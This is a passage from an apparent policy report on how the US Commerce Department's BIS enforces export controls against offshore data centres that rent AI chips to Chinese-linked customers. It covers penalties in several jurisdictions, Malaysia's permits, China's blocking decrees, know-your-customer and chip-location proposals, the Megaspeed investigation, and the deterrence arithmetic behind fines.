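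ZTE is the best-known case of a ban on a very large company. BIS activated a suspended denial order against it in April 2018, and within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to a $1 billion settlement. BIS was willing to ban a company with many customers, but the ban was too damaging to keep in place.

Nordic Maritime, a much smaller company than Applied Materials, received a 15-year ban, while Applied has been able to keep trading under its suspended order. This may reflect leniency towards large companies, but Nordic had also ignored a direct warning and made false statements to investigators, whereas Applied settled and admitted its conduct.

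BIS can impose penalties that fall between a fine and a total ban. Its guidelines allow a denial order that covers only certain items, destinations or customers, and BIS can suspend part of an order or revoke part of a licence. For example, it could stop a provider from receiving new AI chips at one Malaysian site for a year but allow spare parts and security updates. This would barely affect the site's existing customers but would stop the provider from growing there. If the violations continued, BIS could extend the ban to the whole country and then to the region.

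The November 2026 rule already includes such a threat, to restrict future exports to operators that miss its 90-day deadline. This threat is more believable than a total ban because BIS can carry it out without switching off anyone's servers. The same is true of licences for Malaysia and the other four countries, which BIS could refuse to a provider's suppliers.

A provider can also offset a narrow ban more easily. One with a million chips worldwide could send the 500 a month meant for Malaysia to Japan instead, and offer its customers computing power there. To prevent this, BIS would have to limit the provider's total growth abroad, or at least extend the ban to every site that shares work with the banned one. To deter violations, a ban has to cost the provider more than it earned from the unlawful rental, allowing for the chance that BIS never finds out, and a ban on one site may not cost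 that much.

Even so, the reply is largely convincing. BIS can limit a ban so that it hurts a provider's expansion but leaves hospitals and government departments online. Suppliers must then know which site each part is going to and which items the order allows, which is difficult in practice. Solventum had to track only one partly suspended permission, and 87 devices still reached the customer.

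## How do other countries punish the same conduct?

Most countries do not punish a company for renting out computing power, because they do not require an export licence for it. They do control electronic transfers of software and technology, but usually only if the item is on a control list or the sender knows it will be put to a weapons or military use. Model weights do not clearly fall under any entry on those lists. The table compares the EU with seven other jurisdictions.

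| Jurisdiction | Does it control rented compute? | Does it control electronic transfers of software and technology? | Who is liable? | Heaviest administrative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not specifically | Yes | Whoever decides to send the item or make it available | Varies by member state; in Germany, €500,000 for negligence and €10 million for a company whose manager broke the law deliberately |
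| UK | Not specifically | Yes | Exporter or sender | No fixed civil fine; customs can settle instead of prosecuting |
| Japan | In principle, no | Yes | Exporter or provider of the technology | Export ban of up to three years |
| South Korea | Not specifically | Yes | Exporter or sender | Ban of up to three years on trade in controlled items |
| Taiwan | Not specifically | Unclear, as the law is mainly about goods | Exporter | NT$3 million (about $100,000), or loss of trading registration |
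| Singapore | Not specifically | Yes | Exporter, sender or broker | Loss of permits; large fines are criminal |
| Malaysia | Not specifically | Yes | Exporter, sender or broker | Loss of permits; large fines are criminal |
| China | Not specifically, though its law can cover services | Yes | Exporter, and companies that knowingly serve it | Ten times the turnover of the illegal business, and loss of the right to export |

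Suppose a company sells controlled software for $10 million and sends it abroad without a licence. BIS could fine it up to $20 million. China's Export Control Law sets the fine at five to ten times turnover, which would be $50 million to $100 million, and the authorities would also confiscate the profits. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act allows a fine of three times the value for a first offence, or $30 million here, but only a court can impose it. Taiwan's fine would be at most about $100,000 if the software went to an unrestricted destination, while sending it to a restricted one is a crime.

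In Germany, a company that negligently exports a controlled item commits an administrative offence, while a manager who does so deliberately faces up to five years in prison. Britain also treats unlicensed exports as crimes, with up to ten years in prison for deliberate evasion. Breaches of British trade sanctions can bring a civil fine of up to £1 million or half the value of the breach, but sanctions fall under a separate body of law.

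The Japanese and South Korean bans look rather like a BIS denial order, except that they bind only the company that broke the law.

### Rented computers and hosted software

Japan reaches the same result as BIS did in 2009, for slightly different reasons. Hamamoto (2026), in *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, explains that the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for exporting goods, which it defines as movable property, and for providing certain technology. Servers in a Japanese data centre don't move, and computing power is not information about how to design, make or use something, so neither requirement applies to renting out computing power alone. But Hamamoto found no official Japanese statement confirming this, so a Japanese provider has less protection than an American one had before November 2026.

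Japan's trade ministry considers hosted software to be provided as soon as a customer can use it, even if the customer cannot download it. A cloud operator that installs controlled software on its servers and lets a foreign company run it may therefore need a licence. BIS's 2014 opinion on online shops came to the opposite conclusion. If Japan put an advanced AI model on its control list, selling API access to foreigners could also need a licence, though it would not under the traditional American view.

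An operator in Japan can also get into legal trouble for teaching a foreign customer how to tune a controlled system. This may count as technical assistance, which the law treats as providing technology.

The EU has not settled the question. Its Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, defines exports to include transmitting software or technology electronically and making it available electronically to people outside the EU. This could include software on a server that foreign customers can reach. The regulation also calls for general licences or agreed interpretations for some transmissions, "such as transmissions to a cloud" (European Union, 2021).

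Companies are still waiting for most of that guidance. *Export controls in the context of cloud computing* (2025), from AmCham EU, the American business lobby in Brussels, repeats a request first made in 2021 for the European Commission to explain what counts as an export in the cloud and who the exporter is. *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, proposes that the customer who causes the transfer, not the cloud provider, should get the licence. This is close to what BIS advised in 2009, and it suits the association's members. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) reported that British guidance already agreed with the American opinions on software that customers use without downloading.

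The EU also requires a licence for technical assistance with listed items when the provider knows that the items are for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. An operator in Frankfurt that knowingly helped design a missile could therefore be liable. An operator that rented 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer would probably not break EU law, although it would need a licence from BIS.

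### AI technology leaving China

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. It covers controlled goods, technology and services that leave the country or that a Chinese person or company provides to a foreigner. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence to give a foreign partner a controlled model, even if the file never crossed the border.

If a developer gives the model away, there is no turnover to multiply, so the law sets a fine of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The maximum is almost twice the American limit for a single free transfer.

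China also penalises companies that serve an unlawful exporter, including freight firms, banks and e-commerce platforms. They face fines of up to five times the turnover involved, but only if they knew about the violation. BIS can charge a company with aiding a violation even if the company did not know about it.

These penalties apply to items controlled under the Export Control Law, and those items may not include most AI models. China keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and other trade laws set the penalties for violating those restrictions. In 2020 it added the kind of algorithm that apps use to recommend content. The AI technologies that the Commerce Ministry proposed adding in October 2026 would also go into this catalogue.

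### Malaysia's permits

In July 2025 Malaysia started requiring permits for high-performance AI chips of American origin. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that the requirement covers chips entering or leaving the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) describes it as covering export, transit and transhipment, which would leave out chips that arrive in Malaysia to stay. Under either description, the requirement applies to moving chips and not to renting them out, so the cloud operator in the example chain could let the Singapore tenant use 800 H100s without breaking Malaysian law.

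The government plans to make data centres disclose how many chips they have that are subject to US export controls, and it has started collecting information about their customers. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry had no details of operators' customers in China, because no law had required operators to disclose them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data centre bill in parliament in 2027. BIS's deadline for existing services is 17 February 2027, so operators will probably have to comply with US requirements before domestic rules are complete.

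Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not let companies use their Singapore connections to evade them. Taiwan has gone further on hardware, adding Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. The server maker in the example chain may therefore need permission from two governments for the same shipment.

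### How BIS reaches a foreign data centre

A government can normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. The Malaysian operator's rental falls into neither category. BIS instead bases its authority on the chips, which it treats as subject to American law wherever they are.

As the Bosch case showed, that can include products made abroad with American technology or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that such a product may have no American parts. Since American companies design most advanced AI chips, and factories everywhere use some American tools, very few of these chips are outside BIS's reach.

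BIS can have authority over a chip in Johor without being able to enforce that authority. Its officers cannot inspect a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's permission. If BIS fines an operator that has no American assets, it will struggle to collect, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

BIS relies instead on what the operator still needs from American companies and their suppliers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating in November 2026. Many of the others presumably still have to buy most of their equipment. Analysts told the newspaper that operators with Chinese-linked customers faced uncertainty over supplies and expansion, and that demand was likely to shift towards American customers and operators without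 Chinese links. BIS had not fined any of these operators, but the prospect of losing supplies was already affecting their plans.

The Entity List can achieve more if the local government helps. According to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over alleged chip diversion, and six related entities in late November 2026. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The American listing restricts supplies but does not itself require any of this, and a landlord could normally go on renting floor space to a listed company. Malaysia's instruction made the restriction much closer to a ban on doing business with the seven.

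Some foreign companies settle because they want to keep trading with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the sensors Bosch sold to Huawei as having consumer uses in phones, watches and cars. Such sensors do not normally need an EU export licence, so the sales that cost Bosch $36 million may well have been lawful in Germany. Bosch also agreed to give up profits from the sales, and BIS suspended about $3.6 million of its fine as credit for what the company paid.

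An operator with no American business has less reason to settle. If it already has all the chips it wants and serves mostly Chinese customers, it might keep running them until they wear out. BIS would also have trouble building a case without the operator's records, which may be subject to local confidentiality rules.

### Pressure on governments that tolerate evasion

BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule. It may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, a lower status in the US export-control system, or measures against the companies involved, including Entity List designations and temporary export bans.

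The US has put similar pressure on governments before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a 2022 rule that let BIS tighten controls on companies whose governments prevented American officials from checking how they used controlled items. Under BIS's policy at the time, if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS could put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days, it could add the company to the Entity List. A company could be penalised in this way even if it was willing to be checked.

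The new warning is broader, because import restrictions could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. ECRA covers exports, so the US government would need another legal basis for restricting imports. BIS already helps run tariffs on steel and aluminium under a law on imports and national security, but lax supervision of Malaysian data centres may not meet that law's requirements.

A lower export-control status could make it harder for a country to buy many kinds of American goods. The United Arab Emirates benefited from the opposite change in July 2026, when BIS moved it to a more favourable country group and made it eligible to import some satellites, military items and industrial equipment without a licence. BIS also approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion as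 one reason, alongside military cooperation and support for an American operation. Other governments can therefore be fairly sure that cooperation helps, but not that good chip controls alone would earn the same treatment.

Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* quotes the country's second finance minister as saying "We will comply". It also reports an estimate by the bank CIMB that the American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027 in a worst case, with six months of disruption to data centres and a quarter of current construction postponed. This is quite small against expected growth of around 5%, and a government might reasonably prefer it to the risk of trade restrictions on its other industries.

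Malaysia has not accepted every American suspicion, though. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that its trade minister had seen no evidence that data centre tenants were re-exporting chips in violation of American rules. He wanted names and shipping documents before acting. BIS would have to decide whether a government that asks for proof is tolerating evasion or following its own procedures.

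### Laws that punish compliance

A company that obeys BIS may break the law in another country. Blocking laws forbid companies from complying with certain foreign measures, and counter-sanctions laws let a government retaliate against those that do.

China issued two such decrees in April 2026. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice rule that a foreign measure improperly extends a state's power beyond its own borders. According to Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026), the ministry considers international law, how closely the foreign state is connected to the conduct, and the harm to China. It can then order companies not to comply with the measure. A company that disobeys may face a fine, an asset freeze, a ban on data transfers or a place on a "Malicious Entity List". Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction*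 (2026) adds that affected Chinese citizens and organisations can sue whoever enforces the measure.

Suppose the ministry made such a finding about the November 2026 rule, and the cloud operator in the example chain then cut off the tenant. The parent in China might sue the operator in a Chinese court. If the operator had no assets or customers in China, it could probably ignore a judgment against it, just as an operator with no American business could ignore a fine from BIS. An operator with data centres in both Johor and Shanghai could not ignore the judgment so easily. It could apply to BIS for a licence or persuade the tenant to stay below 758 H100s, but the tenant might not be satisfied with either.

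The second decree, number 834, may interfere with the customer checks that BIS expects, because it puts the collection of supply-chain information inside China under closer scrutiny. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) interprets this as increasing the risk of checks that already break Chinese data or security laws, not as banning ordinary ones. Even so, a supplier that sends investigators to find out who owns the tenant's parent would be wise to get Chinese legal advice first. Mondaq also warns that ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could lead to an investigation.

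China has used Decree 835 sparingly. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) mentions two findings by mid-September, both concerning EU investigations of Chinese companies. One involved Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the other involved the online retailer JD.com's attempt to buy a German chain. A finding against an American chip rule would be a much bigger step, because many companies in China's supply chains also depend on American permission.

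The EU has had a blocking law since 1996, but it applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Export controls on chips are not among them, so a European operator can comply with BIS's rule without breaking the blocking law.

The EU's experience also shows how hard these laws are to apply. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank that was under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying a listed American law, it has to prove that it wasn't. The court also accepted that a company might be exempt from the EU's ban on obeying such laws if the ban would cause it disproportionate losses. A cloud operator facing a similar law would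 be safer if it had a commercial reason for dropping a customer and recorded that reason at the time.

### The argument over sovereignty

China objects to the principle behind the US restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman who called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered with China's normal trade with other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted.

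The form of those countermeasures was still undecided when the two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen later that week. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points to critical minerals as one possibility, because China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Such retaliation would affect American industry in general, not the data centres that obey BIS.

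BIS answers that it is controlling American technology, not Malaysian data centres. In the rule, it describes the computing power as "based on U.S. technology". Nobody has a right to buy American chips, and a seller can normally attach conditions to a sale. On this view, an operator that dislikes the conditions can buy its chips elsewhere.

This answer works well for future sales but less well for chips an operator already owns. An operator that bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 did not agree to ask BIS before taking on a new customer in 2027. Buying elsewhere isn't much of a choice either if BIS also claims authority over most of the alternatives. The warning to governments is even harder to describe as a condition of sale, since Malaysia could face trade restrictions for allowing something its own law permits.

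China's own rules weaken its objection. In October 2025 it announced, but soon suspended, licence requirements for some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and these closely resembled the American rules. Under Decree 835, China also claims authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China. Malaysia could object more credibly, because the rule affects its territory and companies most directly, but so far it has asked the US government for clarification and told its data centres to comply.

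## How are violations found, and what has enforcement achieved?

BIS has to learn who is using a foreign data centre before it can penalise anyone, but it developed most of its methods for tracking goods. Smuggling a chip usually involves a false address on a customs form or an empty slot in a rack, whereas an operator can rent chips to a Chinese company with accurate shipping papers and every server in place. The evidence of the rental is in contracts, invoices and log-in records that belong to the operator and its resellers.

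### Suppliers' records

Investigators can begin with the seller, which is often easier to reach than the buyer. When they looked into the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, they asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (Diaz Trade Law, 2026) predicts that suppliers will respond by demanding more documents about end users from distributors and resellers.

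The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for companies that make, package and test chips, introduced checks earlier in the supply chain. It includes a "Know Your Customer" form for vetting buyers and, according to Miller & Chevalier, was still in force in mid-2026.

These records show where chips went, but a data centre's customers can change every month. The monthly reports on shipments to American groups in Malaysia and the other four countries name the recipient's ultimate parent but not its customers. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on selling certain chips to China requires licence applicants to list remote users who are in China or certain other countries, or whose parents are, but applicants can only list the users they know about when they apply.

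A supplier that asks buyers too many questions may also lose the sale. Nvidia, at least, is under pressure to ask more, and announced an expanded export-control programme on 30 November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

### Inspections

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether it still has the goods and is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the bureau's work.

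Physical inspections work well against smuggling, because an inspector can compare serial numbers with shipping records and notice missing servers or new ones that nobody has unpacked. But in the Malaysian data centre in the example chain, 800 H100s training a model for the tenant would look the same as 800 H100s working for a local bank. To tell them apart, the inspector would need the operator's account records, and perhaps the reseller's, which may be confidential.

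BIS also has few people to send. It had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas in July 2026, according to written testimony by the agency's head (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Malaysia alone had 55 approved data centre projects in operation in November 2026.

### Self-disclosure, informants and the press

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, but the reports can come years after the violations began. BIS dates Bosch's unlicensed sales to Huawei from September 2020 to September 2024. BIS can still impose a fine after a four-year delay, but a six-week training run would have finished long before. Operators also cannot report a violation if they do not know that a tenant is Chinese-owned, and those that do know may choose not to report it.

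A company's employees may be more willing to talk than the company itself. A salesperson often knows who is behind an account, and the engineers know which language the customer's staff use on support calls. BIS has no award programme of its own, so employees have less reason to take the risk. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* points them to the Justice Department's Corporate Whistleblower Pilot Program, which covers export-control violations and can pay awards in successful cases.

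A Senate panel backed a BIS whistleblower programme in July 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). A year later, Congresswoman Julie Johnson questioned Kessler about the agency's lack of protections for informants (Office of Congresswoman Julie Johnson, *Johnson in Committee*, 2026). The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects.

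An informant's award on a fine the size of Applied Materials' would be $25 million to $76 million, a strong incentive to report. But the award depends on BIS collecting money. An informant would get nothing if BIS suspended the whole fine, as it did with Lambda Research, put the company on the Entity List instead of fining it, or fined a Malaysian operator and could not collect.

Outsiders sometimes find what officials miss. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* recounts that researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 24 public contracts for Chinese military AI systems and found that American companies had designed nearly all the identifiable chips. Rental contracts are private, so researchers have no comparable archive to search. Most of what the public knows about offshore rentals, including those of Tencent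 and INF Tech, comes from journalists.

### What an operator can learn about its tenant

The operator has better information than BIS, its suppliers or the landlord. Most of it comes from records that a cloud business keeps anyway.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered name, address, directors and shareholders | Owners hiding behind a nominee, forged papers, and anyone the tenant is working for |
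| Payment | The paying company, its bank and its country | The original source of the money, if a reseller or affiliate pays |
| Usage | Number of chips, hours of use, volume of data, and network addresses of log-ins | The user's real location behind a VPN (a service that disguises it), and what the model is for |

An operator can use billing records alone to calculate the most training a tenant could have done, without looking at any of the tenant's data. If the tenant rents 800 H100s for 30 days, the chips can perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for 2.59 million seconds, or about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 4% of the threshold in the abandoned control on model weights, so this rental by itself could not have produced a model that reaches the threshold.

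Inspecting customers' data would reveal more, but it would break the confidentiality that many of them pay for, and it might not help. A customer-service chatbot for a Chinese-owned shop may be hard to tell from one for a Malaysian-owned shop, even for someone who can see the code and training data.

Usage records show operators how many chips a customer has but rarely reveal a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, so in this respect the November 2026 rule is easier to apply than BIS's May 2025 policy. The records are still little help with a customer like the Singapore consultancy working for a Beijing bank, because the consultancy has accurate papers and pays its own bills.

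Resellers make everything harder because they hold the identity and payment records. The operator sees one large, punctual customer in Singapore.

### Customer-identification rules

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, a practice called "know your customer". In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for American cloud providers. The rule would have required them to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses, and to report any that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.

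Commerce had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its AI reporting requirement, and it has not issued a final rule since. The proposal covered American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to the independent Malaysian operator in the example chain.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made a more targeted proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the duty to check customers to apply only above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to spare ordinary customers and raised as technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim argued that renting out computing power allows more precise control than selling hardware, since a provider can limit how much a customer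 gets and withdraw it at any time.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose a broader role for providers, who would protect their systems and customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what developers tell regulators about their training runs, and cut off developers that break the rules. Verification could be valuable because a regulator otherwise has only the developer's word for how much computing power a training run used.

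If providers had to report to one government office, BIS could also catch a tenant that splits its work between unrelated operators to stay below the limit in section 744.24, because an official with all the reports could add up the chips. The operators might still not need a licence, since BIS applies the limit to single or linked data centres, but the official could ask whether the sites were really separate.

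The drawback is that the US government would hold a list of every large cloud customer. American companies might accept that, but foreign operators and governments would be much less likely to.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is. One method is to time a message to the chip and back. For example, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the message has travelled no more than 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server.

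Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, so a faster reply rules out Shenzhen. A slower reply proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and uses it to reply from Malaysia.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, though Congress had not agreed on a final text. Location checks could make smuggling much riskier, but they would not detect the tenant in the example chain, because the checks would correctly show that the tenant's chips were in Malaysia.

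The Senate's defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which addresses rented compute more directly. The White House added provisions to the act that target Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. The act would also give Congress more oversight of chip exports.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement arm is small for an agency with worldwide responsibilities. Peters put its funding at $87 million in fiscal year 2025. According to Kessler, it had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked Congress for $301 million and 669 positions for fiscal 2027. The request would increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

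Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would bring in enough fines to cover their cost, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is plausible for cases like Applied Materials but less so for rentals, where the operator may be abroad and investigators may have to trace several layers of resellers before they can name a defendant.

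More agents will help only if they know where to look. After the October 2022 chip controls, CSIS found that BIS analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government databases they used often crashed. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company in days that might take years to uncover. Even with those tools, the analysts were already finding more suspicious companies than BIS had staff to inspect. CSIS recommended an extra $44.6 million a year. The budget rose by $44 million for fiscal 2026, but only after several more years of new controls.

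### What the penalty totals measure

Kessler told Congress that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He added that by July 2026 the agency had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

The two statements are hard to reconcile if the $324 million consists only of administrative penalties, because BIS would have needed $648 million in penalties by July. The main settlements of early 2026, with Applied Materials, Bosch, Exyte, Solventum and Coastal, total about $294 million. The 2025 figure therefore probably includes criminal fines or forfeitures from joint cases with the Justice Department.

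Peters gave different numbers for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September: $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, over $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. That makes $278 million, about three times what the enforcement arm cost to run.

By any of these counts, enforcement has brought in far more money than before, but a few large cases account for most of it. Applied Materials paid 86% of the $294 million, and Cadence's $95 million civil penalty was about half of the $192 million. The penalties also came years after the conduct. Applied shipped its machines in 2021 and 2022 and settled in February 2026, so the totals depend more on when BIS closes its cases than on how many companies are breaking the rules now.

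### AI chip prosecutions and the number of smuggled chips

The most serious cases involving AI chips are criminal. By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Kessler described an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through South-East Asia. In another case, a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

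All of these cases involve physical hardware, which officials can sometimes seize. In the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors allege that after the authorities detained a shipment of chips, one defendant discussed what story to tell. Remote access to chips involves no shipment that officials could detain at the border.

The cases probably cover only part of the trade. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The research group Epoch AI put the total by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, perhaps a third of China's computing capacity, according to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026).

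These figures aren't directly comparable. One estimates the number of chips in a single year, while the other estimates total computing power over several years, with a B200 counting as more than two H100s by TPP. Researchers base both estimates on evidence such as reported smuggling cases and have to judge how many sales leave no trace, which is why the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

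Estimates of chip smuggling leave out offshore rentals because the rented chips never enter China. No comparable estimate exists of how much foreign computing power Chinese developers rent without a required licence.

### Megaspeed

The nearest thing to an enforcement case against an AI cloud platform is the investigation of Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments set out the main events in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk and others summarised:

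- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments have not announced any charges.

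*لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia technology and placed it in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, which apparently served customers in China remotely. A BIS official visited the Malaysian site in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes. American officials suspected that someone might ship the equipment elsewhere after the visit, and that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

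Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia decided to stop selling. The chips may have come through third parties or directly from Nvidia, which says it had the Commerce Department's permission. During those eight months, in an October 2025 letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a case of chips reaching China through shell companies.

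BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 26 months after the visit to the Malaysian data centre. The companies now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the legal basis for the listings as a "significant risk" of involvement in diverting chips, which is not a finding that diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

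Chris McGuire, a former White House official, criticised BIS for leaving out of Megaspeed's listing a designation that would extend it to more foreign-made products, since most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. The omission probably matters more for less powerful hardware.

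Diplomatic concerns caused delay, as did the work of finding evidence. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the government had held off listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

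### Who has paid so far

| Type of company | Examples | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Seagate, Applied Materials, Bosch, Coastal, Solventum | Shipping goods to listed companies, or helping to | Fines from $1.6 million to $300 million, some suspended |
| Software firms | Cadence, Lambda Research | Sending software, updates or design technology | $95 million civil penalty; $2 million, suspended |
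| Intermediaries and contractors | FedEx, Exyte, Nordic Maritime | Carrying parcels, causing a transfer, using leased equipment | $500,000; $1.5 million; 15-year ban |
| General software and cloud companies | SAP, Microsoft | Giving people in sanctioned places, or restricted organisations, access to software or online services | Settlements with Treasury and BIS |
| AI cloud platforms | Megaspeed | Suspected diversion of chips | Entity List, no fine |

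BIS does not appear to have fined any provider for renting out AI computing power. The closest cases are those against SAP, under the embargo on Iran, and Exyte, over equipment for a chip factory. Kharon (2026) reports that Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had not realised that moving goods between companies inside China could need an American licence. Many data centre operators may likewise not realise that a change of customer could need one.

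The lack of fines is weak evidence of how BIS will use its new rule. Renting out compute was mostly lawful until 19 November 2026, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If a case then takes as long as Applied Materials' did, the first settlement over remote access might not come until about 2031.

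## Would these penalties deter a cloud provider or an AI developer?

A cloud operator deciding whether to serve a Chinese-owned tenant without a licence has no past fines to go by, but it can still weigh what it would earn against what it might lose. Economists usually analyse this choice with a model Gary Becker published in 1968. According to *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026), Becker argued that a penalty must be both large enough and frequent enough to deter misconduct.

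In the simplest version of the model, a company breaks the law if its gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a violation earns $1 million and the fine is $10 million, the company goes ahead if it thinks the chance of a fine is below 10%. This 10% is the break-even chance, and the lower it is, the easier the company is to deter.

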